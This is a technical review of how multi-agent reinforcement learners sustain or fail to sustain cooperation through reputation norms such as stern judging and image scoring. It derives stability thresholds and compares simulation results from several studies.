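Now let the learner refuse once and then go back to helping. It saves c in the first meeting. In the second, its partner sees the bad label with probability q and gives nothing, so the learner loses qb on average. But the learner helps in that second meeting, which restores its good label, and from the third meeting on everything is as before. The bad label does its damage exactly once, one step later, so the loss counts with weight γ:

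value of helping − value of refusing = γqb − c

Helping is better if γq > c/b. With γ = 0.9 and q = 1, refusing once is worth 5 + 0.9 × 35 = 36.5, while helping is worth 40.

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, the discount factor γ must exceed 0.2 if partners always see the label, and 0.8 if they see it a quarter of the time. If they see it a fifth of the time or less, no γ below 1 is enough. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, that q must exceed c/b, is the special case γ = 1, where the agent values the next meeting as much as this one. Because the condition depends on the product of γ and q, a designer can make up for short-sighted learners by showing reputations more often, but only until partners always see them.

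Geng and colleagues also simulated this case with 100 agents, b = 5, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, and the agents went from refusing everyone to discriminating. With these values, γq is about 0.9, more than four times the required 0.2. The result is therefore consistent with the formula but does not show where the threshold lies.

We can use the formula to find when discriminating is the better choice, but not how much helping results. For that, we can draw an inference from the rules of the model. Suppose every label is visible. When a good agent meets a bad one, the good agent must refuse and becomes bad, while the bad agent helps and becomes good, so the number of bad labels stays the same. When two bad agents meet, both refuse and remain bad. Every exploratory refusal adds a bad label and nothing removes one, so in the long run everybody is bad and nobody helps. If agents instead overlook a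 tenth of the labels, they help some bad partners by mistake, and doing so earns or preserves a good label. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, about 95 per cent of agents then have good labels. Under this version of image scoring, cooperation therefore lasts only if agents miss some of the labels.

### Why the right estimates hold once they have formed

All agents in such a population learn at the same time, so their partners' behaviour may change, and a strategy that is best now may not be best later. Geng and colleagues proved a theorem that establishes when this is no longer a risk.

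A plan gives every agent one action for each situation it can observe. Whether Q-learning agents can settle on a plan depends on the long-run value of each action in each situation when everybody follows the plan, apart from occasional exploration. If the planned action is strictly better than every alternative, for every agent in every situation, the plan is stable under Q-learning, and small disturbances to the agents' value estimates die out. If a planned action is strictly worse than some alternative, the agents cannot settle on that plan.

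The proof uses the smallest difference in value, Δ, between a planned action and its best alternative. As long as every estimate is within Δ/2 of its correct value, no learner's preferred action changes. Each learner then faces partners who behave in a fixed way, so Q-learning moves the estimates back towards their correct values.

In the example with γ = 0.9 and fully visible labels, the gap is 3.5, so each estimate can be off by 1.75 before anyone changes behaviour. If partners see the label only a quarter of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.125. Discrimination is still stable, but the estimates, which are close to 40, must be accurate to within about 0.06. A population just inside the threshold is stable largely in theory, because the theorem describes the average course of learning at a small learning rate, without the noise of individual meetings.

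The same criterion holds for actor–critic learning, in which the agent stores its probability of taking each action separately from its estimated values and uses those values to adjust the probabilities. The criterion also resembles the stability test by Glynatsi and colleagues, although they did not discount the future.

The theorem does not guarantee that learners starting elsewhere will reach the plan. Universal refusal also satisfies the criterion, because the difference between helping and refusing is then −c in every situation.

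### What if the learner may help bad partners?

The image-scoring result depends on the rule that agents always refuse to help bad partners. This rule fixes half of the discriminator's strategy in advance, so agents learn only whether to help good partners. Geng and colleagues state this restriction and present the result as the stability of discriminators against unconditional defectors.

From their equations we can also infer what would happen if one learner in a population of discriminators could choose freely whether to help a bad partner, a case they do not analyse. Helping costs c. Image scoring gives a good label for helping anyone, so the learner gains the same qb in the next meeting as it would by helping a good partner. The difference in value between helping and refusing is again γqb − c.

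As the conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues implied, the same return cannot justify both helping the good and refusing the bad. Under image scoring, a free learner does best to help everyone if γq is above c/b and no one if it is below, so no discount factor makes the learner a discriminator.

Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated games between two agents. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, is not a stable outcome when both agents learn. An agent facing a tit-for-tat player gains equally from cooperating whatever happened in the previous round, because the other player will copy the cooperation in the next one. If γ exceeds c/b, the agent's best reply is always to cooperate, and otherwise it is always to defect. A tit-for-tat player thus teaches its partner to cooperate unconditionally, as discriminators do under image scoring. Both strategies respond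 to what the other agent did without considering whether it had a good reason.

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after both players have done the same thing and defects otherwise, so its returns depend on the situation. If an agent cooperates right after a one-sided defection, the players' actions differ again, and its partner defects in the next round. The strategy is stable if γ exceeds c/(b − c), which is 0.25 in our example.

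In reputation games, the norm can give agents a reason to treat good and bad partners differently. Geng and colleagues let agents choose freely in every situation and found that all of the leading eight strategies are stable if γ > c/b, provided that everyone sees every label and exploration is very rare. The payoffs under two of these norms show why. With b = 5 and γ = 0.9, helping a good partner is better than refusing by 3.5 under both stern judging and simple standing. Helping a bad partner is worse than refusing by 1 under simple standing and by 5.5 under stern judging, whereas under image scoring it is better by 3.5.

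A stern-judging learner therefore has a stronger reason to refuse bad partners than to help good ones, but it gets much less practice at refusing.

### The learner's own reputation as an input

Everything above assumes that the learner can see its own label. Without that information, the look-ahead term has nothing to carry back.

Suppose the table lists only the partner's label. The next situation s′ is then the label of the next partner, who is drawn at random from the population whatever the learner has just done. The expected value of γ max Q(s′, a′) is therefore the same after helping as after refusing, so helping is worth c less than refusing. Even a very patient learner would come to prefer refusal. It would still receive fewer gifts while its reputation was bad, but this would lower the estimates for helping and refusing alike.

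A learner whose Q-table includes its own reputation label can store a higher value for being good than for being bad, and helping leads to a good reputation. This is an inference from the update rule, since neither of the two Q-learning experiments discussed here compares learners with and without this input.

In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, agents observe both their own label and their partner's, which gives four situations instead of two. Anastassacos and colleagues are unclear about whether agents in their earlier experiment also observe their own label. In describing the learning algorithm, they write that the states are the opponents' reputations, which would leave out the agent's own label. But they also say that an agent decides using both labels, and they sort the learned policies into 16 types. If agents observed only their partner's label, only four types would be possible.

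The results of Anastassacos and colleagues tend to support the fuller reading, in which learners can connect their own label with what they receive. When they added fixed discriminators to a population under stern judging, the learners became discriminators themselves, which is hard to explain if they could not make that connection. But without fixed discriminators, most learners ended up refusing. Impatience cannot be the reason, because γ was 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the failure to the equilibrium of universal refusal, but a missing input would have produced much the same outcome, so anyone repeating the experiment should state exactly what the agents see.

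### Passing the learning signal through the reputation system

A learner can model how other agents form and use reputations and calculate the effect of its own acts from that model, instead of gradually learning the value of a good reputation in a table. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method. In its game, a donor can give any fraction of a full donation. The recipient then issues a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor, which joins the donor's public record. Nobody tells the learner what a high signal means, and it receives no bonus for cooperating or for having a good record.

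The method alternates between three steps. First, the learner plays real games and records how much each opponent gave and what signals it issued. Next, it fits a small neural network to each opponent's giving and another to its signals. Finally, it replays the recorded meetings with these networks in place of the opponents. Every link in the replay is now a smooth function, so the learner can calculate how its total reward would change if it had given slightly more:

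effect of giving more = −c + b × (change in its signal) × (change in its record) × (change in a later gift)

Here each change is the response to a small change in the quantity before it, starting from the learner's gift. The −c is the immediate cost, and the product is the delayed benefit, traced along a chain from the recipient's signal to the later donor. There are usually many such chains, because a later donor's gift also changes that donor's own record, and so on through the population. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in neural networks, adds up the contributions of all the chains in one pass.

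Lin and colleagues checked this on a game with three agents and three meetings. They raised one weight in the first agent's network by 0.0001, replayed the game and divided the change in that agent's reward by the change in the weight. The result was 0.0101, and backpropagation gave 0.0100.

Three standard policy-gradient methods, DPG, DDPG and TD3, served as a comparison. They also adjust a policy toward higher reward, but they get the direction from a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action from sampled rewards. The learner faced two opponents with fixed rules in each of three tasks. In the first, it had to learn how much to give to two stern-judging discriminators. In the second, it had to learn which signals to issue about a defector and a "proud" cooperator, who gives more when its own record is good. In the third, it had to learn both giving and signaling, with a defector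 and a "hybrid" cooperator, who gives more when its own record and the recipient's are good.

In all three, the best response depends on the situation. The scores are percentages of what the learner would earn under full cooperation, with defectors still giving nothing:

| What the learner trained | Opponents | Reciprocity gradient | Standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | Two stern-judging discriminators | 72–93% | 30–49% |
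| Signals | Proud cooperator and defector | 96% | 53–61% |
| Both | Hybrid cooperator and defector | 99% | 69–80% |

The standard methods settled on one constant output for both good and bad partners. Lin and colleagues attribute this to delayed credit. Early in training, the critic's estimates give almost no information about which way to move, and the policy drifts to a constant before the critic has learned anything useful. The refinements that DDPG and TD3 add to DPG did not help, and neither did training TD3 for longer. The paper is inconsistent about which constant they reached in the combined task, describing almost no giving in the main text but almost full giving in the appendix.

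The gap between the methods may also have a simpler cause. The critics received the same input as the policies, and the policy for giving appears to have read only the recipient's record. If so, the critics, like a Q-learner that cannot see its own label, could not have learned the value of a good reputation however long they trained. The reciprocity gradient does not need the learner's record as input, because its calculation runs through a replay that already includes that record. This too is an inference, which could be tested with a baseline that sees the learner's own record. Until someone runs that test, the gap is weaker evidence about policy gradients in general than it appears from the table.

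The new method's figure of 72 per cent for giving comes from runs in which the learner had direct access to its opponents' rules. When it had to model them from observation, seven runs in ten produced a conditional policy, and those seven averaged 68 per cent. For the signalling task, the paper reports 96 per cent in one place and about 66 per cent in another.

The 99 per cent score is more robust, since all 20 runs succeeded, but the same agents could meet again in those games. When each donor met each recipient only once, as strict indirect reciprocity requires, the score fell to 80 per cent. In these games the learner issued the same signal about everyone, though it still gave conditionally in six of seven runs. The standard methods scored 62 to 69 per cent under the same conditions.

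Some of Lin and colleagues' sanity checks are directly relevant to image scoring. In one, the opponents reported every donation accurately, which is a graded form of image scoring, and gave according to the recipient's record. The learner could treat partners with bad records differently, but it gave almost the maximum to everyone in every version of the task and earned 89 to 95 per cent of the reference, as the calculation for a free Q-learner predicts.

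The learner also settled on giving to everyone when it played among larger groups of stern-judging discriminators. With four or more of them, nearly everyone was in good standing, so giving to everyone was close to the best response. Even under a norm that penalises unconditional help, then, a learner may not learn to discriminate if bad partners are rare enough. All of these results concern one learner among opponents who never change. They show what a learner can work out about an existing reputation system, but not what happens when everybody is learning at once.

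### Cooperation that does not depend on reputation

Learning agents sometimes cooperate for reasons unrelated to reputation. Geng and colleagues analyse two such cases. An experimenter who looked only at the rate of helping could mistake either for successful indirect reciprocity.

The first kind of cooperation is an artefact of too little exploration. Two Q-learners play the donation game with no labels and no memory, so each has two estimates, one for helping and one for refusing. Refusing always gives a payoff c higher than helping, and mutual refusal is the only strict equilibrium. Yet if both learners start with high enough estimates, they can end up helping nearly all the time.

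A learner often updates its estimate of the value of its preferred action and rarely updates its estimate for the other. While two learners both prefer to help, their estimates for helping stay near the value of mutual help, and their seldom-tested estimates for refusing slowly rise. Once refusing has the higher estimate, both switch to it. Each then gets almost nothing, and the estimate for refusing falls fast because it is now updated often. The estimate for helping has barely changed, so it is soon higher again, and both go back to helping. The two estimates stay close to equal, and the learners spend most of their time preferring to help.

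Geng and colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium. It exists only if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

which is about 0.55 for b = 5 and c = 1. At an exploration rate of 0.1, by their formula, helping is the preferred action about 98 per cent of the time. With more exploration the learners test both actions often enough to find out that refusing pays more, and the effect disappears above the threshold. The derivation assumes that the two learners start with identical estimates and therefore switch together, which real populations will do only roughly. Even so, most experiments use exploration rates far below 0.55, so a high rate of helping alone does not show that agents have learned to value a reputation.

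In the second case, helping is in the agent's interest because refusing damages an environment that both players share. A donation costs 1 and is worth 5 when the environment is productive and 2 when it is degraded. The environment is productive in the next round if both agents help and degraded if either refuses. The agents see the environment's state but nothing about each other.

An agent that refuses saves 1 now, and in the next round its partner's help is worth 3 less. Helping is therefore better if

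γ × (5 − 2) > 1

or γ above one third. The calculation is the same in both states, since mutual help preserves a productive environment and restores a degraded one, and so the agents learn to help unconditionally. Unlike in the model by Jiang and colleagues, helping is always a sacrifice here, and only the next round repays it.

Unconditional help is stable only if an agent that refuses now loses something later. It is unstable in the reputation game because a bad reputation is the only source of that loss, and unconditional cooperators do not impose it, since they help everyone. It is stable in this game because refusing degrades the shared environment, which harms the agent later even if every other agent always helps.

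Universal refusal to cooperate remains stable when agents rarely explore, because one agent cannot restore the environment alone. Each agent also has less influence in a larger group. Geng and colleagues studied groups whose members contribute to a common pool, which multiplies contributions by 2.8 in the productive state and 1.2 in the degraded one. Each defector adds to the risk of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. Unconditional contribution is then stable only in groups smaller than 2.8 + 1.6γ, so even very patient learners can sustain it only in groups of four or fewer.

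## Where populations of learners settle

Refusing to cooperate with anyone is stable under every norm, for both Q-learners and imitators. Under some norms, discrimination (cooperating only with partners in good standing) is also stable, and under one of those norms, so is cooperating only with partners in bad standing. Populations of learners can therefore settle on very different behavior under the same rules.

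### The possible end states

We can describe a mixed population, as a single learner experiences it, with one number, g. This is the chance that a random partner helps an agent with a good label, minus the chance that it helps an agent with a bad one. If everyone discriminates, g is 1. If everyone is an antidiscriminator and helps only those labelled bad, g is −1. If everyone defects unconditionally, or everyone cooperates unconditionally, g is 0 because no one looks at labels.

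A good label is worth g × b in the next meeting. For a learner that sees its own label, an act of help that turns a bad label into a good one pays if γgb is greater than c. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, g must exceed 0.2. Leaving errors aside, the learner's best reply under each norm is:

| Norm | g above 0.2 | g between −0.2 and 0.2 | g below −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | help only the good | refuse everyone | help only the bad |
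| Simple standing | help only the good | refuse everyone | refuse everyone |
| Shunning | help only the good | refuse everyone | refuse everyone |
| Image scoring | help everyone | refuse everyone | refuse everyone |

A reply can last only if g stays in the same column once everyone adopts it. Universal refusal always meets this condition because it holds g at 0. Discrimination meets it under the first three norms, although under shunning hardly anyone has a good label. Under image scoring, learners who face discriminators start to help everyone. This lowers g to 0, and refusing becomes the better choice again.

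Antidiscrimination lasts only under stern judging, where everyone ends up with a bad label and so helps everyone else. It lasts there among learners as well as in evolutionary models. Smit and Santos found that stern judging led their Q-learners fairly consistently to one of the two conditional rules.

Agents who all cooperate conditionally can slide into defection if they disagree about what a label means. Suppose half the population discriminates and half antidiscriminates under stern judging. The discriminators are always good and the antidiscriminators always bad, so each group helps its own members and refuses the other's. Half of all meetings end in help, but g is 0, and any agent would do better to refuse everyone. To keep g above 0.2, one group needs at least 60 per cent of the population.

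As Anastassacos and colleagues point out, the agents would earn the highest total reward if they all kept cooperating unconditionally. But unconditional cooperation puts g at 0, where each learner gains c by refusing, so populations pass through it without settling there. The exceptions are populations whose learners explore too little or almost never meet a bad partner.

### Ten learners under stern judging

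Anastassacos and colleagues tested 10 Q-learners under stern judging, with a central judge that made one mistake in a thousand verdicts. The learners played 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, so each had about 40 encounters per episode. The learning rate was 0.01, the discount factor 0.99 and the exploration rate a constant 0.1. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each benefit-to-cost ratio and measured cooperation over the second half of the episodes.

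At a ratio of 10, cooperation averaged about 40 per cent. At a ratio of 5 there was almost none, and stern judging did no better than a norm that labels everyone bad whatever they do. Most agents ended up refusing to cooperate with anyone. An evolutionary model of about ten agents at the same ratio predicts much more cooperation, which Anastassacos and colleagues give as 75 per cent in one passage and 70 per cent in another.

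There are two proposed reasons why learners fall into universal refusal. Each agent learns as if the others will go on behaving as they do now, and refusing is best against fixed opponents who ignore labels. Early behaviour is also erratic, so an agent's first experiences are a poor guide to the strategies that others will eventually adopt. Agents with random tables are as likely to favour bad partners as good ones, so the population starts near g = 0, in the middle of the range where refusing is the better choice, and agents first learn that refusing avoids the cost of cooperating.

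### Five hundred learners and a tipping point

In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), 500 Q-learners played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with random partners, and each saw its own reputation label and its partner's. Under stern judging and simple standing, the population converged on discrimination and cooperated. Under image scoring, shunning and the norm that labels everyone bad, it always ended in mutual defection.

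This matches the table above except under shunning, where discrimination should be able to last. The labels probably explain the exception. If agents choose at random under shunning, at most half of those who meet a good partner get a good label, and nobody else does, so the number of good labels roughly halves with each round of meetings. The learners soon have hardly any good partners to practise with.

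Under both successful norms, discriminators and defectors competed until the share of discriminators reached a tipping point, after which the remaining agents quickly began to discriminate too. If the population contains only these two strategies, g equals the share of discriminators, and the tipping point in the table is 20 per cent for every norm except image scoring, under which learners go past discriminating and help everyone. The model by Jiang and colleagues also gave a single threshold for imitators under all four norms.

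Chiva Gil found, however, that it takes fewer discriminators to trigger the change under stern judging than under simple standing. Chiva Gil does not explain why, but two differences between the norms would contribute to this result.

Under stern judging, agents who still help everybody lose more by helping a bad partner, so they learn to discriminate sooner and add to g.

The other concerns how much practice learners get with good and bad partners. When agents choose at random, half of them are good under stern judging, but two thirds are good under simple standing. Learners under simple standing therefore meet good partners twice as often as bad ones, and find out sooner that refusing good partners saves money. This pushes g below zero, where learners under simple standing have no way back to cooperation.

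Chiva Gil also compared four ways of updating the Q-table under stern judging, at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8:

- Online Q-learning revises one entry after every meeting.
- Online SARSA does the same, but looks ahead to the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available.
- Average batch Q-learning collects many meetings and then moves each entry once, towards the average of what the agent experienced.
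- Sequential batch Q-learning also collects many meetings, but works through them one at a time.

Of the two batch methods, sequential updating moves the entries for common situations further towards their new values than those for rare ones, while averaging moves both by the same fraction. With a learning rate of 0.01, an entry that comes up 100 times in a batch moves about 63 per cent of the way to its new value under sequential updating and 1 per cent under averaging. An entry that comes up once moves 1 per cent under both.

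Randomness in the updates helped populations reach the tipping point. So did a step size that depends on how often the agent has visited an entry, as in the sequential method. Chiva Gil concludes that the outcome depends largely on whether learners discover the long-term benefit of a good reputation before defectors take over.

### Learners in two groups

In many real populations, people treat strangers according to their group as well as their record. Smit and Santos modelled such a population, with a 90 per cent majority and a 10 per cent minority. Each agent sees whether a partner is good or bad and whether it belongs to the agent's own group. A strategy therefore specifies four actions, so each group has 2⁴ possible strategies. A norm can apply one rule to meetings within a group and another to meetings between groups, which gives 2⁸ norms. Smit and Santos tested all 2¹⁶ combinations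 of a norm, a majority strategy and a minority strategy for evolutionary stability, at a ratio of 5 and with error rates of 1 per cent.

If the majority refused to cooperate with anyone, no stable combination had a cooperating minority, but a majority could go on cooperating while the minority refused everyone.

Group sizes alone explain this. Only a tenth of a minority agent's meetings are with its own group. If only that group notices labels, a good label is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the agent, which is less than the cost of 1. If only the majority notices labels, a majority agent still gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from a good one. The number of stable combinations stayed the same when Smit and Santos varied the majority's benefit-to-cost ratio between 1.2 and 10.

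They also measured fairness, as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Norms that ignore group membership produced fair outcomes, though not always cooperative ones. Norms that treat the groups differently could produce either fair or unfair cooperation. When one group ignored group membership, the other did not discriminate by it in any stable combination, so a biased norm did not always lead to biased behaviour. In the fairest and most cooperative outcomes, either stern judging or simple standing governed each kind of meeting.

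In one stable but unfair outcome, majority agents help only one another and minority agents help nobody. With the standard settings, agents would help in nearly four fifths of all meetings, but the minority would earn nothing.

A different kind of unfairness arises when stern judging applies within groups and image scoring between them. The published figures, 87.5 per cent cooperation and a fairness of 0.87, fit a majority that discriminates among its own members but helps every minority agent, and a minority that helps no one. (The appendix lists the majority's two rules the other way round, which would give less cooperation.) Image scoring rewards majority agents for helping anyone in the other group. Minority agents get that help whatever they do, so they have no reason to earn it, and they end up richer than the majority. Unconditional help can survive here because majority agents discriminate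 among themselves, which makes a good label valuable to them.

Smit and Santos then replaced the theory's infinite populations with 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners. They raised the ratio to 10, set the learning and exploration rates to 0.1, and ran each norm 50 times for 250,000 interactions. Some of their results were:

| Norm within groups | Norm between groups | Cooperation, theory | Cooperation, learners | Fairness, theory | Fairness, learners |
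|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 97% | 65% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Stern judging | Shunning | 97% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Stern judging | Simple standing | 97% | 61% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Shunning | Stern judging | 85% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Simple standing | Stern judging | 97% | 13% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 97% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

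The theoretical figures are for the most cooperative stable state under each norm. In the last row that state is universal refusal, and the learners' 10 per cent cooperation comes at least partly from exploration. If random choices split evenly between the two actions, exploration alone makes defectors help in about 5 per cent of meetings. Exploration also limits cooperation among discriminators to about 88 per cent under stern judging at this exploration rate. If every run ended in either defection or cooperation among discriminators, the 65 per cent for stern judging would mean that about seven runs in ten reached cooperation.

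Simple standing does far worse than stern judging. In theory the two rules support the same amount of cooperation, but learners almost never reached that level under simple standing. The rule for meetings within groups matters most, because 82 per cent of meetings are within groups. Cooperation stayed below 17 per cent in every combination that used simple standing for those meetings.

Stern judging applied to everyone was the only norm in the table that produced both substantial cooperation and fairness above 0.9 among learners. Using simple standing between groups instead left cooperation almost unchanged but cut fairness from 0.91 to 0.54. Smit and Santos describe three about equally common outcomes under that mixed norm. The fairness scores in the bottom rows mean little because the groups have hardly any gains to share.

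Smit and Santos conclude that under norms like stern judging, learners consistently come close to the theoretical levels of cooperation and fairness. This overstates the match, since cooperation under stern judging reached 65 per cent, compared with the 97 per cent possible in theory. They suggest that part of the gap exists because learners' labels and strategies change at the same pace, whereas the theory assumes that labels settle before anyone changes strategy. At lower ratios, cooperation was less likely and depended heavily on the learners' starting values.

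### Why the experiments disagree

| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Chiva Gil | Smit and Santos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 10 | 500 | 50, in two groups |
| Own label as an input | unclear | yes | no |
| Updates | after each episode | four schemes compared | after each meeting |
| Stern judging | about 40% at a ratio of 10, almost none at 5 | cooperation | 65% at a ratio of 10 |
| Simple standing | not tested | cooperation | 9% at a ratio of 10 |

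Chiva Gil attributes the earlier pessimistic results to the learning algorithm and to what the agents can see. If the ten learners could not see their own labels, that alone might account for their defection. But learners do not always need to see their own labels to cooperate. The learners in two groups did not see theirs, and most of their runs under stern judging still reached cooperation. Their update rule largely makes up for the missing input.

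The number of agents is a less likely explanation, at least if it acts through chance at the start. When ten agents begin with random tables, a ratio of 5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, cooperation is worthwhile for a learner if, among its nine partners, those who favour one label outnumber those who favour the other by at least three. This happens in about 24 per cent of random starts. With 500 agents, a large enough imbalance almost never arises by chance, yet the 500 agents cooperated. Large numbers may still help later, because one agent's change of strategy barely affects the behaviour a learner faces.

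The conflict over simple standing is harder to resolve. Stern judging has two cooperative end states and simple standing has only one, so under stern judging a random push away from g = 0 in either direction leads to cooperation. That might make success twice as likely, but not seven times as likely. The remaining difference could come from the division into groups, the one-sided game or the update rule. Chiva Gil's short paper gives no learning rate, exploration rate or discount factor, and does not state the ratio for the runs with 500 agents, so nobody can yet say which of these matters. Running simple standing with one feature changed at a time would settle this.

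The distribution of cooperation over runs would also be more informative than the mean, because with a tipping point, single runs tend to end near full cooperation or near none. The 40 per cent that Anastassacos and colleagues report could mean that about eight of 20 populations cooperated and the rest defected, or that all 20 cooperated some of the time.

### Random errors can free learners from defection

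Learners remain in a stable state only while their estimates stay close to the correct values. Real learners estimate from a limited number of meetings, so a run of good or bad luck can move them into another basin of attraction.

Geng and colleagues calculated the size of these fluctuations. If an agent averages over a batch of B meetings before each update, the random part of the update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so cutting the batch to a quarter of its size doubles the noise. Entries that the agent seldom visits are noisier because fewer of the B meetings involve them.

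They tested the effect in a stag hunt without reputations. Two cooperators got 4 each, two defectors got 1 each, and when only one agent cooperated, it got 0 and the defector got 2. All agents started out defecting. With small batches they soon switched to cooperation, and with large ones they stayed where they were. For an agent that plays against a copy of itself and rarely explores, the rate of escape from defection is roughly proportional to

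exp[ −(B/α) × (1 − 0)² / (4 − 0)² ]

The 1 − 0 is what an agent loses by cooperating among defectors, and the 4 − 0 is the difference between a lucky and an unlucky attempt at cooperation. With α = 0.1 the exponent is −0.625B, so increasing the batch size B from 16 to 32 makes escape from defection about 22,000 times rarer. The corresponding exponent for leaving cooperation is −40B, so although noise moves agents both ways, in this game they leave defection far more easily than they return to it.

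This account is consistent with Chiva Gil's finding that randomness in the updates helps. Both Chiva Gil and Geng et al. relate their results to an earlier paper by Barfuss and Meylahn, *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023), which Chiva Gil describes as a study of two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The formula suggests another reason for the defection among the ten learners. Learning is less noisy when the ratio B/α is higher. The ratio was 10 for Smit and Santos, who updated after every meeting with α = 0.1. Anastassacos and colleagues used α = 0.01 and about 40 meetings per update, which makes the ratio about 4,000 if the agents averaged over the batch and 100 if they processed it one meeting at a time. The paper does not specify which they did. In either case, their learners had less noise to move them out of defection.

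Nobody has derived escape rates for reputation games, and the evidence from simulations is mixed. Geng and colleagues attribute the move from defection to discrimination in their image-scoring run to sampling noise, but g was already well past the tipping point of 0.2 before any agent had learned anything. The exploration rate started at 1, so agents at first chose at random, except that the rules required them to refuse partners they saw as bad. Good agents therefore received help half the time and bad agents only 5 per cent of the time, which put g at 0.45. Geng and colleagues' simulations of the leading eight are better evidence because agents could choose freely with every partner. Starting from tables that favoured defection, those agents could reach each of the eight strategies.

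### One set of parameters, two outcomes

*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of two end states side by side. In its model, 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid each play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. An agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, rises by a fixed step when it cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects.

No agent looks at a partner's reputation before it acts. It sees only how many of the five agents in its neighbourhood, itself included, are cooperating. Reputation enters through the reward from which the agent learns:

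reward = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

Here r is the average reputation of the four neighbours. An agent learns from its own payoff alone when its neighbours are defectors, and mostly from its neighbours' payoffs when they are reputable. Zhao and colleagues stress that reputation leaves the payoffs of the game unchanged and gives no direct incentive to cooperate. But it does change what the agents try to maximise, so the model is closer to one in which agents come to care about their neighbours than to one of indirect reciprocity.

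The game is a donation game in which helping costs the donor t and gives the recipient 1 + t. For t up to 0.42, where the benefit-to-cost ratio is at least 3.4, the population reached full cooperation. At high t it always defected. In between, around t = 0.45 to 0.47, runs with identical settings could end in either cooperation or defection. At t = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80 per cent cooperation and others with none.

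Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by t and raises the neighbours' average by about (1 + t)/4. Weighting the two by 1 − r and r shows that cooperation gives the higher immediate reward when

r > 4t / (1 + 5t)

which is 0.56 at t = 0.47. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, an agent needs three cooperating neighbours out of four. A lone cooperator has no chance, while one on the straight edge of a large block has exactly three.

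In the simulations, defection spread first, and the outcome then depended on whether any cluster of cooperators survived and grew large enough to expand. If one did, it merged with others and took over most of the grid. In cooperating populations, agents learned to prefer cooperation once two of the five agents in their neighbourhood cooperated. In defecting populations, agents hardly ever saw a neighbourhood with three or more cooperators, and the entries in their learned tables for that situation still held much of their initial randomness.

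Zhao and colleagues also found a limit to the benefits of noise. Cooperation emerged only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high. A higher learning rate makes estimates noisier, which would speed up the escape from defection in the stag hunt. But on the grid, with t = 0.42, it drove the population into full defection, because agents overwrote what they had learned about cooperation before its delayed benefits could accumulate.

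## Moving a population out of defection

Chance doesn't reliably move learners out of universal refusal, so researchers have tried to do so deliberately. Under universal refusal, g (the extra chance of help that a good label brings) is close to zero, well below the 0.2 that makes helping worthwhile when b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. An experimenter can add agents that act on labels, start the population with g already high, or change the reward so that helping is worthwhile even when g is zero. These measures don't all produce the same kind of cooperation.

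### Adding fixed discriminators

Anastassacos and colleagues used a method known as seeding, replacing some of their ten learners with agents that never learn and always discriminate. The remaining agents learned for 50,000 episodes under stern judging at a ratio of 5, conditions in which learners hardly cooperate without seeding. Cooperation rose sharply once two of the ten agents were fixed discriminators.

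The tipping point agrees with the theory. Suppose that all the learners still refuse everyone and that one of them, which can see its own label, considers helping. Each fixed discriminator is one of its nine possible partners and so adds 1/9 to g. Leaving errors aside, the learner's gain from helping instead of refusing is:

| Fixed discriminators among ten agents | Helping a good partner | Helping a bad partner |
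|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −1.55 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −2.10 |
| 3 | +0.65 | −2.65 |

With two fixed discriminators, refusing everyone is no longer the best reply. The gain from helping a good partner is small at first, but every learner that starts to discriminate raises g for the others. In general, the share of fixed discriminators must exceed about c/(γb). This threshold does not depend on population size, which explains why Anastassacos and colleagues needed the same 20 per cent in populations of other sizes. They tested seeding only at a b/c ratio of 5. The formula predicts that about 10 per cent would be enough at a ratio of 10, and that about 50 per cent would be needed at a ratio of 2.

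The last column of the table shows why the learners became discriminators rather than unconditional cooperators. Under stern judging, an agent that helps a bad partner loses its good label as well as the donation. With two fixed discriminators, the total loss is 2.10, which is 21 times the gain from helping a good partner.

Learners also get plenty of practice with partners labelled bad. While most learners still refuse everyone, stern judging keeps about 44 per cent of agents labelled bad. Once all learners discriminate, their random exploration leaves about 4 per cent labelled bad. The opposite convention, helping only those labelled bad, eventually died out because every fixed agent rewarded the good label.

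Fixed agents that helped everyone would not have this effect on Q-learners, because they would add nothing to g. People may respond differently, because they tend to imitate and reciprocate. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few undercover bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation in human groups, especially if the bots are spread widely across the network.

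Results with people are mixed, however. Groups with identifiable bots did no better than those without, and in another experiment several well-dispersed undercover bots did not help, whether they always cooperated or reciprocated. The 20 per cent threshold was found for Q-learners under an effective norm, and these results give little reason to expect the same number for people.

Even among Q-learners, 20 per cent may be too many fixed agents. Anastassacos and colleagues note that such agents are easy to add in a virtual environment but may be impractical where they have to be physically present. The method also needs far more of them if the learners must learn how to judge as well as how to act.

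### Starting some agents as discriminators

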